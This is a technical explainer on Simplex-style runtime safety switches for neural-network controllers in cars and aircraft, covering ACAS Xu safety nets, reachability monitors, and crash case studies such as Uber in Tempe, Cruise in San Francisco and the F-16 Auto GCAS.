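Computing time is another obstacle. On the laptop, the simulation of one aircraft ran about 55 times faster than real time. If one processor simulated 15 aircraft in turn, it could cover only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions, while crossing the circle took nearly two minutes. Faster code and more processors would help. A late answer only returns the aircraft to the stored plan, but if answers are usually late, the network will rarely control the aircraft.

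### Real-time reachability on small cars

In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) tested online prediction on one-tenth-scale racing cars, in simulation and on a physical track. Their switch used a chain of boxes to enclose every position the car could reach if it held the network's current command for one second. It handed control to the backup if any box touched a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car. If time remained, it repeated the calculation with steps half as long, which made the boxes fit more tightly and could clear a false alarm.

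The check had 25 milliseconds to finish in each 50-millisecond control cycle. On the small car's own computer, it missed that deadline in no more than 0.03% of cycles on average. At 1 m/s, the longest check in a one-minute run averaged about 32 milliseconds, so the deadline was not a hard limit. The computer ran ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee when a program will run.

Musau and colleagues tested three main controllers in simulation: one that followed the centre line of the track, a neural network that steered from camera images, and one that steered towards the widest gap. They varied the speed, the obstacles and the number of other cars, and did five one-minute runs in each of 12 settings. Adding up their results gives the following totals.

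| Main controller | Runs with a collision, no switch | Runs with a collision, with the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Centre-line follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The switch prevented most of the network's collisions but made the gap follower worse. All ten of the gap follower's collisions with the switch happened at 0.5 m/s in the smaller group of cars, where it had never collided without the switch. The backup was a slower version of the same gap follower, limited to 0.3 m/s and programmed to stop within half a metre of an obstacle. One possible explanation is that a car that slows or stops on a racetrack becomes an obstacle to the others.

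These collisions don't contradict the Simplex proof, because the experiment did not meet the proof's conditions. Musau and colleagues did not verify the backup because they wanted to study the switch. The switch also checked whether the network's command would cause a collision, not whether the backup could still recover the car. A car can avoid collisions for the next second under the network's command and still end that second too close to a wall for the backup to save it. In later tests with a much longer prediction, the collisions stopped, but the backup was in control much more of the time.

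Uncertainty about the car similarly reduced the neural network's share of the driving. When the switch had exact values for the car's position and dynamics, the network drove about 80% of the time. When the switch had to allow for errors of 45% in the model, the network's share fell to 38%. When the position also had to be estimated from sensors, the share fell below 2%, because the boxes had grown so large that they nearly always touched something. A Simplex switch can be made safe against almost any uncertainty, but when the uncertainty is large enough, the backup controller does most of the driving.

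### Foundation models behind the boundary

More recent proposals apply Simplex to much larger models. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (October 2026) set out a research agenda for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. Such a model might interpret a scene, reason about it and plan a route. Zheng and colleagues do not expect anyone to verify it completely. They would let the model propose any behaviour, but its commands would reach the actuators only while a Simplex layer detects that the conditions for safe operation are met.

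In the agenda's design, a filter corrects individual unsafe actions, and a verified controller takes over when correction is no longer enough. That controller might brake, hover or abort a landing. The agenda cites RusTReach, which combines real-time reachability with a learned navigation policy and symbolic planning, as an example of how such components can be combined. It reports no tests of its own.

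The Simplex proof applies to a foundation model as well as to a small network, because it does not depend on the network's size. The difficulty is meeting the proof's other assumptions. Engineers can calculate a braking distance, but a condition such as "the landing site is clear" has no simple formula. Zheng and colleagues would set some of the monitor's thresholds by testing, such as how uncertain the model may be before the backup takes over. They stress that such thresholds provide empirical evidence, not formal guarantees. A switch that depends on one therefore has a statistical safety claim, even if the rest of its logic is proved.

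The state estimate is a bigger problem. The proposed monitor reads a symbolic world model, a structured description of objects and their relations that foundation models help build from sensor data. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that if this description omits a pedestrian, later reasoning can be formally correct but based on a false picture of the world. The switch would then classify every state as recoverable and let the vehicle continue. Keeping the foundation model away from the actuators does not solve this if the monitor still depends on that model's output, so designs such as Perception Simplex add a separate check on obstacle detection.

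## When can a stored table correct every known error of a network?

A Simplex switch accepts any command from which the backup could still recover, so a network can make many mistakes without triggering it. Engineers can correct these mistakes too if they already have the right answer for every possible input. Before the network enters service, they can run it on every input and, wherever it is wrong, store the right answer for the aircraft or car to use instead. The best-studied example is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

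### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS X is a family of systems intended to replace the equipment that now instructs airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS Xa gives vertical instructions to airliners, and ACAS Xu, which is for unmanned aircraft, adds horizontal turns. The designers estimated how likely two aircraft are to turn, climb or descend. A computer then used these probabilities to score every possible instruction, called an advisory, in advance for every situation, mainly by the risk of a collision. The scores are stored in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the best score.

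For horizontal turns, seven variables describe a situation: the intruder's distance, bearing and relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system can advise a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five tables, one for each previous advisory. Each table covers nearly 90 million situations and takes up 944 MB, while one of the latest flight management computers has 512 MB of memory in total.

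Neural networks can compress the tables about a thousandfold. The best-known set has 45 small networks, which together need about 2.4 MB. But Julian and Kochenderfer point out in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) that simulation cannot guarantee the networks are right in every encounter, because it covers only a finite number of them.

The networks are wrong most often when a turn is needed, which is when errors matter most. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the original tables. The networks agreed in 92% to 99% of situations where the tables call for no turn, but in only 57% to 70% of those where the tables call for one. Most situations need no turn, so the average hides the lower agreement on turns. Some of the disagreement may come from changes to the tables, since the networks date from an early prototype.

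In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) showed that these networks can cause near collisions even with perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight. Their program usually found such an encounter within a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. In another, the advice changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision, just as the intruder's bearing passed from −180° to 180°, two values for the same direction. Random testing finds few of these cases. In 1.5 million simulated encounters at a constant altitude difference, they found about 17. When the altitude difference was changing, most batches of 1.5 million contained none.

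### Building and using a safety net

A safety net is a small table that contains the right answer for every input on which the network is known to be wrong. In the simplest version, engineers build it as follows:

1. They list every grid point, meaning every combination of input values for which the original table has an entry.
2. They train a network on the whole table. Overfitting, normally a fault, is welcome here because the network will never receive any other inputs.
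3. They run the finished network on every grid point and compare its advisory with the table's.
4. Wherever the two differ, they store the grid point and the table's advisory in the small table.

In flight, the system repeats a short procedure every second:

1. It measures the situation and rounds it to the nearest grid point.
2. It looks for that grid point in the small table.
3. If it finds an entry, it issues the stored advisory.
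4. If it finds none, it runs the network and issues the network's advisory.

The result always matches the original table at the grid points, because the small table has an entry for every point where the network is wrong, and the engineers have already checked that the network is right at the rest. The small table acts as the backup, and the search for an entry serves as the monitor and switch. A worse network makes the small table larger but doesn't make the advice at those points less correct.

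This reasoning assumes that the network gives the same answers on the aircraft as it did during the check. Processors can differ slightly in how they round arithmetic, which might change which of two advisories with nearly equal scores is chosen. Engineers should therefore repeat the check with the final program on the final hardware.

### The first study, with 304,000 boxes

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) introduced the safety net for horizontal turns in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They checked regions instead of single points. To keep the work manageable, they fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second and considered only aircraft that had already lost vertical separation. The grid lines of the three remaining variables (distance, bearing and relative heading) divided the input space into 304,000 boxes.

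Each box needed a proof that every advisory the network could give anywhere inside it was one the table also gives for that box. The tool DeepPoly first calculated a range that was certain to contain all the network's outputs, and possibly some values the network never reaches. If the whole range was acceptable, the box passed. Otherwise the result was inconclusive, and the box was checked with two slower tools, Reluplex and Planet. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes for each set of networks, and the slower tools took two days or more. Any box that failed went into the safety net along with the table's entries.

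The two selected designs agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases. Their safety nets took 162 kB and 39 kB, while the networks reportedly took 122 MB and 218 MB. The network sizes are hard to explain, because the smaller design had 50 nodes in each layer and its 122 MB is more than 2,000 times the 53 kB that Boniol and colleagues give for a similar network. The figure may be a mistake or include something besides the networks.

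### The German Aerospace Center's safety nets

Damour and colleagues didn't publish the details needed to repeat their work. In 2026, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center released a complete implementation with *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They used two simplified open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X, one for horizontal turns and one for climbs and descents. They trained networks with two to seven hidden layers and 25 to 200 nodes per layer, using three different activation functions (the formulas that determine each node's output), and trained each combination five times.

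Networks with three to five hidden layers and about 50 to 100 nodes per layer gave the smallest safety nets. More layers made the results worse, and wider layers made them less consistent. Training the networks to pick the best advisory instead of reproducing all the scores also helped. Damour and colleagues had found the opposite, but they had tested only one network shape. The final systems had the following sizes and speeds.

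| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Grid points where the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Average time per advisory | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

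The times come from a powerful workstation's processor, and an aircraft's computer would be slower. But the system has one second to produce each advisory, so speed is unlikely to be a problem.

Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB that the full ACAS Xu table needs, but their simplified systems have far fewer grid points, so the comparison exaggerates the reduction in size. Half a byte is enough to identify any advisory in either system, so a plain list of advisories, one for each grid point in a fixed order, would take about 1 MiB for the horizontal system and 17 MiB for the vertical one. Both lists are smaller than the safety nets, and neither needs a network. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would cut the vertical system to about 20 MiB, which is still slightly larger than the list.

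Compression matters more for the full tables, but a network may not be the best way to do it. Boniol and colleagues compressed the full horizontal tables with binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram finds the advisory by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, and it saves space by storing identical sequences of tests only once. Each table shrank from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, with no change to the advisory at any grid point. They cite an earlier thesis in which the networks and safety net for one table needed about 65 MB, even with one variable fixed. The diagrams were also faster on four small embedded computers, averaging 3 to 7 microseconds per advisory, compared with 72 to 514 for the networks alone.

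The diagrams store only the best advisory and discard the scores. When there are several intruders, ACAS Xu has to combine the scores for all of them, so the diagrams work only with one intruder. The 2026 safety nets also keep only the best advisory, so they have the same limitation. A network that reproduced the scores might be more useful with several intruders, but its safety net would have to correct the scores as well as the final choice.

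### What the guarantee covers

The 2026 guarantee applies only at the grid points, and real aircraft are nearly always between them. The horizontal system's grid bearings are 9° apart, so rounding can change the intruder's bearing by up to 4.5°. That shifts the intruder's position sideways by about 3,100 feet at a distance of 40,000 feet, but by only about 80 feet at 1,000 feet. Rounding doesn't change the advice where all the nearby grid points have the same advisory, but it can near a boundary between two advisories.

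Bak and Tran note that a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table, so engineers can check it completely by running every input, whatever the network's design. With rounding, they proved that the early networks avoid near collisions if the aircraft using them flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes.

The boxes in the 2021 study also cover the space between grid points, but the guarantee there is looser. If the table gives "weak left" at one corner of a box and "strong left" at another, the network may give either one anywhere in the box. The original system might choose neither. According to Christensen and colleagues, it interpolates, blending the scores from the surrounding grid points. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) shows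 that blending can make an advisory the best choice in the middle of a box even when it isn't the best at any corner.

Both guarantees also leave any mistakes in the original table uncorrected. Jeannin and colleagues checked about 649 billion grid points in a development version for airliners, assuming that both aircraft kept a straight course and the pilot reacted after three seconds. At 2.3% of the points, the table's advisory could lead to a near collision although a safer advisory was available. Not all of these points are real hazards, because the check assumed that the pilot would follow the first advisory indefinitely, whereas the system can correct its advisory later.

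Some of the table's advice was still plainly bad. In one case, checked with an immediate response to the advisory, an aircraft was climbing towards an intruder that was descending from 1,200 feet above it. The two would have passed through each other's altitude safely, but the table's advisory was "do not climb". The aircraft levelled off and came within 67 feet of the intruder's altitude about 20 seconds later. The developers traced the problem to poor timing estimates and began to improve them. A safety net built from that version of the table would have preserved the error, even replacing a better advisory from the network with the bad one.

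Boniol and colleagues found a similar problem in the horizontal tables. They tested ten properties that other researchers had expected ACAS Xu to have. Those researchers had proved some of the properties for some of the early networks. Four of the ten failed in at least one of the original tables. Either those tables or the expectations are wrong, and checking that a network agrees with a table cannot show which.

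Christensen and colleagues argue that the exhaustive check satisfies several of EASA's objectives for learned components. For example, EASA wants a limit on the errors a network may make on inputs outside its training data, and this network has no such inputs. This is a good argument for crediting the safety net as evidence. However, EASA would still have to relax its exclusion of learned items above level C before an airliner could use one for the most critical functions.

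### Why a pedestrian detector cannot have one

A complete safety net requires a right answer for every input and few enough inputs, or regions of inputs, to check them all. Even collision avoidance is close to the limit of what can be checked. Each network in the simplified horizontal system covers 53,792 grid points, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full range of speeds and distances would raise this to about 1.2 billion.

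Camera images are far beyond that limit. A black-and-white image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. Nobody could check them all, and no table gives the right answer for each. Engineers train a network to recognise pedestrians because they cannot write down exactly which images contain one. A program that could label every image correctly could replace the network, unless it was too slow or too large for the car.

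Safety nets therefore suit networks that imitate an existing calculation with a few inputs. The network that Collins Aerospace trained to recommend cruising altitudes might qualify, because it replaces a conventional algorithm that can supply the right answers. A stored table would hardly help a pedestrian detector. Engineers could store the images that the detector got wrong in testing, but the car will almost never receive exactly the same image again, and the table would have no entries for the detector's mistakes on new images.

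## What happens when the switch acts wrongly, late or needlessly?

Any of the assumptions behind the Simplex proof can fail in service, and a switch that takes control needlessly can also injure people. The earlier braking example illustrates the different errors. The car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its backup, which can only brake, should take over 36.4 m from the obstacle.

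| Error | How it happens | Result for the car |
|---|---|---|
| No switch when needed | The monitor misses the obstacle or misjudges the car's state | The car hits the obstacle at full speed |
| Late switch | The monitor waits for confirmation, the handover is slow, or the threshold assumes better brakes than the car has | The car brakes but still hits the obstacle |
| Needless switch | The monitor reports an obstacle that isn't there, or the safety margin is too wide | The car brakes hard on an open road, and the car behind may hit it |
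| Switch to an unsuitable backup | The backup's manoeuvre is wrong for the situation | The car stops on a railway crossing |
| Repeated switching | The network regains control as soon as the danger passes and then recreates it | The car alternates between braking and accelerating |

The 36.4 m threshold assumes that the brakes slow the car at 6 m/s². If a wet road halves this to 3 m/s², the car still hits the obstacle at about 13.5 m/s, or 30 miles per hour. The switch follows its rule exactly, but on that road the backup would have had to take over at about 70.7 m to avoid the collision.

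A delay can do as much damage as a wet road. If the switch acts one second late on a dry road, the car covers another 20 m at full speed and then hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. Short delays matter this much because a braking car loses most of its speed near the end of the stop. A car that starts braking at 20 m/s is still doing 14 m/s halfway through its braking distance.

### The one-second wait in Tempe

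On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was going 44 miles per hour. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, changing back and forth several times. After each change, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it treated her as stationary or as traffic moving along the next lane. It failed to predict that she would walk in front of the car.

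Uber's system first predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder or more abruptly than set limits allowed. During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for a way around it. The operator in the driver's seat also had a chance to take over, but the system gave no warning when the delay began. Uber said it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

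After the wait, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually. When the wait ended, braking within those limits could no longer prevent the collision, so the system planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

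The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 m from the woman when the system predicted the collision. It was only about 3.5 m from her when the wait ended. Tempe police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop from 43 miles per hour in about 21 m. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed. Braking that hard would have exceeded Uber's limits.

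The car could also have braked at 3 m/s² while the system checked the hazard, and then as hard as possible. In that case it would have hit her at about 30 miles per hour. A false alarm would have caused a second of moderate braking, which a following driver could usually handle.

Volvo had also equipped the car with a conventional automatic emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists and might have prevented the crash, but it shut off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret signals, and because the brake module had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. The car therefore had two different systems that could brake for a pedestrian but no switch that could give control to Volvo's, which left the operator as the only backup.

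Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the system would have done that night.

Uber changed both parts of the design after the crash. The system now keeps an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and it brakes as hard as its limits allow even when it can only make the impact less severe.

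### Why false alarms outnumber real emergencies

Uber was right to worry about false alarms, although its remedy was dangerous. Suppose a monitor makes ten decisions a second and only one in a million is a false alarm. At 36,000 decisions an hour, a false alarm comes about every 28 hours. If the network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, there are about 360 false alarms for each dangerous error, so more than 99% of the monitor's takeovers are needless.

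Whether this monitor makes the car safer depends on how dangerous a needless takeover is. If one needless takeover in 360 causes a crash as bad as the one the monitor prevents, the benefit disappears. Improving the network makes the ratio worse, because real emergencies become rarer while the false alarms continue. If the network makes a dangerous error only once in 100,000 hours, there are about 3,600 false alarms for each real emergency. The monitor therefore has to improve along with the network, or it may eventually cause more crashes than it prevents.

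One remedy is to wait for a second alarm before acting. Two false alarms in a row would occur about once in 3,000 years of driving if the errors were independent, but false alarms tend to come in runs, because a metal plate or a cloud of steam that causes one is usually still there a tenth of a second later. At 20 m/s, the car also travels 2 m while waiting for each additional decision. Uber's wait was equivalent to ten decisions.

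### Honda's needless braking

Needless braking has led to official investigations of ordinary cars. Automatic emergency braking protects against a human driver's mistakes instead of a network's, but its designers face the same choice about when to override. In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating Honda Accords and CR-Vs that braked unexpectedly. Its opening notice, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022), lists 278 complaints and six crashes among about 1.7 million vehicles, and identifies the hazard as rapid deceleration that increases the risk of a collision.

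By April 2024, NHTSA had received 2,876 complaints, according to Carrier Management (2024). It had expanded the investigation to about 3 million vehicles and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can demand a recall. The agency had also counted 93 incidents with injuries and 47 crashes that might be related to the problem. In January 2025, it opened another engineering analysis, of about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports. It had 475 reports of unexpected braking in those models, including three crashes and eight injuries.

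The larger investigation had about one crash for every 61 complaints. If the imaginary monitor's false alarms caused crashes that often, they would cause about six for each one it prevented. The true rate is probably much lower, since drivers are more likely to complain after a crash than after a harmless jolt. The agency also said only that the crashes might be related. But even at a sixth of the one-in-61 rate, false alarms would cause about as many crashes as the monitor prevented.

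### Choosing how early to act

Engineers can prevent some missed and late switches by making the backup take over earlier, but it will then take over more often when it isn't needed. A threshold of 70.7 m would protect the car on the wet road but is nearly twice the distance the car needs on a dry one. A network that planned to brake at 4 m/s² would start braking 50 m from the obstacle, so the backup would always take over first.

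The switch could instead estimate the road's grip and adjust the threshold. This would reduce needless takeovers on dry roads, but an error in the estimate could make the switch act too late or too early, so engineers would still have to decide how much error to allow for.

The right balance between missed hazards and false alarms depends on how much harm each does. Hobbs and colleagues compare a lift with a fighter aircraft. A lift that fails to detect a person between its closing doors may injure them, while a false alarm does little harm because people can almost always take the stairs, so the lift's designers can accept many false alarms. In a fighter, an unnecessary recovery manoeuvre interrupts the mission, so the designers can accept very few. The balance is harder to strike in road vehicles because either error can kill.

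### The wrong fallback in San Francisco

A switch can act in time and still choose the wrong backup. After a collision, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, would either stay where it was or pull over out of traffic. Cruise's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), explains that the car's collision detection software chose between the two based on the other road users involved, where the car was hit and how severe the collision seemed.

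On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and directed the car to pull over. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car moved off again with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

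The woman's body resisted the car's movement and made a wheel spin. The software responded by slowing the car to a halt again, but it never detected that someone was underneath. If the wheel had not spun, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. Staff at a remote assistance centre connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over.

The car had also braked too late. According to Koopman, it could have avoided her completely if it had started braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It sent the braking command only 0.25 seconds before impact, and hard braking began after the car hit her. The technical investigation found no hardware or software failure, so the crash falls under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but is not good enough for the situation.

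Engineers call the end state of a manoeuvre like this pull-over a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable, stopped state that should reduce the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, it does not guarantee the lowest risk. Koopman wants a car that has been in a collision to stay still until the position of every nearby pedestrian is unambiguous, including anyone who may be underneath it. Koopman also thinks a brief wait for remote staff would have been justified, even if the car blocked traffic, and suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move out of the way quickly.

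Uber's car delayed braking, and Cruise's car moved when it needed to wait. The best default depends largely on whether the car is moving. If a car is heading towards a person, each moment of delay makes the collision harder to avoid. Once a car has stopped, waiting usually only causes delay, unless the car is somewhere dangerous, such as a motorway lane or a railway crossing. Designers can therefore reasonably require much stronger evidence before a stopped car moves than before a moving car brakes.

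Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. It told NHTSA that the car would have stayed where it was on 2 October with the updated version.

### Choosing between several backups

The same problem arises in aircraft with several recovery functions. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. One design keeps the recovery functions separate and deals with the most urgent danger first. This makes each function easier to verify, but the aircraft may avoid the ground by flying out of its permitted airspace. An integrated design can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but takes much more time and money to develop.

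Each backup also works only within certain limits. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025), the switch must account for the assumptions behind the backup's guarantee and act before the vehicle reaches a state where they no longer hold. For example, engineers often prove a controller stable using a simplified model that is accurate only near normal operation. If the network has already taken the vehicle far from normal operation, the proof may not establish whether the backup can recover it.

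### Returning control to the network

In the braking example, control can also switch back and forth repeatedly. Suppose the backup takes over when the car is 36.3 m from the obstacle. After 0.1 seconds of braking, the car is about 34.3 m away and travelling at 19.4 m/s. At that speed, the threshold has fallen to just under 34.3 m, so the car passes the safety check by a few centimetres. If the switch immediately returns control and the network accelerates, the backup has to brake again 0.1 seconds later. The car can still stop in time, but its passengers feel hard braking, acceleration and hard braking again within 0.3 seconds.

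Hobbs and colleagues call a switch "unlatched" if it returns control as soon as the vehicle passes the safety check. A "latched" switch keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time passing, the vehicle reaching a particular state or a person approving the return. The stricter return rules that Phan and colleagues used for their rover are an example of latching.

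Rapid switching can also make a vehicle unstable, even if each controller is stable by itself. A stable controller may briefly let the vehicle swing further from its course before bringing it back. If the switch keeps changing controllers at the wrong moments, each one may add to the swing and not have time to correct it. Engineers can prevent this by setting a dwell time, the minimum time a controller stays in charge before the next switch.

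Jäger and colleagues used a dwell time in a controller for a small delivery robot. The robot travels at up to 1 m/s and must stay within 1 m of its planned path, because the pavement is about 2 m wide. A learned controller steers it, and a conventional path-following program is the backup. After the backup takes over, the learned controller regains control only if its next command passes the usual Simplex check and the backup has been in control for at least the dwell time.

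In simulation, this arrangement kept the robot safe and performed about as well as established controllers. Jäger and colleagues have done only preliminary tests on a real robot.

Their rule imposes a dwell time only on the return to the learned controller, so the backup can still take over at once. If the dwell time applied in both directions, a network that had just regained control could make a dangerous error and stay in control until the time ran out. However, a long dwell time keeps the vehicle under a backup that may be poorly suited to the situation. In the racing-car experiments of Musau and colleagues, for example, cars under a slow backup may have become obstacles for the others.

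### Blending the two controllers

Some systems cannot tolerate even one abrupt handover. In *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019) give the example of a pacemaker whose two controllers set different heart rates. A sudden change from 65 to 120 beats per minute could make the patient dizzy. They propose a weighted average of the two controllers' commands, so that control can move gradually from one to the other. An ordinary Simplex switch gives one controller a weight of 1 and the other 0.

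This approach was tested on a small remote-controlled car with two controllers. One was a neural network that steered from camera images, and the other followed the lane with conventional image processing. A separate learning program adjusted the weights to make the car fast while keeping it on the track. The car left the track 60% less often than with the network alone and drove faster.

The average of two safe commands can be unsafe. If the network steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, an equal blend drives the car straight into it. The backup's safety proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the vehicle carries out the backup's commands in full. Ramakrishna and colleagues therefore recommend blending only for systems that can tolerate occasional violations of their limits.

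Engineers could keep the Simplex guarantee by having the switch check the blended command as it would check the network's command. Most handovers would then be smooth, but the switch could still hand over abruptly when safety required it.

### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is a successful example of an automatic override. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started to recover now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

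Hobbs and colleagues report that its designers put their requirements in this order:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere with the pilot.
3. Prevent collisions.

Ranking collision avoidance last among the system's priorities proved critical to its acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", in which the aircraft pulled up with no collision imminent, would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, leaving them without its protection in a real emergency.

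Auto GCAS stays inactive when its recovery could be dangerous, such as during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or at an excessively high angle of attack. It also stays inactive if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit, for example, could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The pilot can interrupt a recovery at any time.

To avoid interfering, the designers needed to know how late the system could act. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They then rated the timing of each recovery and their anxiety. From this, the designers set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the point where a recovery would just scrape the ground. They do not count an activation within those 1.5 seconds as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already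 have pulled up.

Auto GCAS therefore uses small margins and leaves some gaps in protection so that it raises very few false alarms. For instance, it does not act during landings, when an aircraft has to approach the ground. Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller margins for low flying, which gives them less protection but fewer needless recoveries.

The F-16s received the system in autumn 2014. In May 2016, it saved the student pilot who had lost consciousness over Arizona. An altitude warning had sounded, and the instructor had twice radioed the student to recover. The system began its recovery at about the time of the third call. An alarm alone would have been useless because the student could not respond. This recovery shows that the system could act late enough to satisfy pilots and still save an aircraft, though one case does not give a success rate.

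Hobbs and colleagues also say that test pilots trusted Auto GCAS more when they learned that it was 98% reliable. That reliability would be far too low if an airliner's safety depended on the system alone. But Auto GCAS only has to act when a trained pilot has failed to, so each aircraft it saves is an improvement on having no system.

Auto GCAS also has an easier task than a car's monitor. The ground does not move, and engineers can map it before the flight. The same recovery works almost every time the system acts, and the aircraft usually has nothing above it to hit. A car's monitor has to detect people and vehicles that can move unpredictably, and even braking correctly may cause a collision with the car behind.

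## What if the monitor and the backup must perceive the world too?

The F-16's ground collision system can rely on a stored map, but a monitor that protects pedestrians has to find them with sensors. Neural networks do this best, so engineers may end up using one network to monitor another.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide a vehicle's knowledge into two parts to show where the difficulty lies. The local model records what is around the vehicle now, such as the road layout and other road users. The domain model describes how those things behave, such as how quickly a car can brake. Engineers can write the domain model by hand, and a conventional guard can use it to check a planned manoeuvre. But the guard also needs the local model, and if a network built that model, the guard's check will omit whatever the network left out.

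Changing the vehicle's task sometimes avoids the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless shuttle bus, which would not need sophisticated perception if it ran on an isolated track instead of a shared road.

### Safety rules that share the driving system's perception

Some safety rules for self-driving cars, such as Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and NVIDIA's Safety Force Field, check the car's actions but not its perception. Both aim to stop the car from creating dangerous situations.

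A rule of this kind might set the minimum distance to the car ahead. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The one ahead brakes at 8 m/s², and the one behind takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s². The car ahead stops in 25 m. The car behind covers 10 m before it starts braking and another 33.3 m before it stops, so it needs a gap of at least 18.3 m. Engineers can verify every step of this calculation, but the rule doesn't help if the perception system misses the car ahead.

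Bloomfield and Rushby criticise both proposals for relying on the same local model as the main driving system. They make the same criticism of REDriver, which checks a car's planned path against Chinese traffic law. These checks can catch a bad plan, but if the perception system misses a pedestrian, only a separate emergency backup can help. So a manufacturer's claim to have an independent safety layer means little until it is clear which sensors and perception software the layer uses.

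### Four ways to trust perception less

The simplest separate backup is automatic emergency braking, which can work with a basic radar and conventional software. American rules will require it on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the American Automobile Association found that current systems help somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss four ways to improve on these systems.

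| Option | What it adds | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse sensing | A second perception system with different sensors or software | The two systems rarely miss the same object |
| Layered monitors | A learned safety system between the main system and a conventional backup | The backup detects the dangers that the learned systems miss |
| Very narrow operating conditions | Several simple backups, each for one kind of situation | The car can tell which situation it is in |
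| Checkable explanations | Reasons or results that another program can check | The checking program has reliable knowledge of its own |

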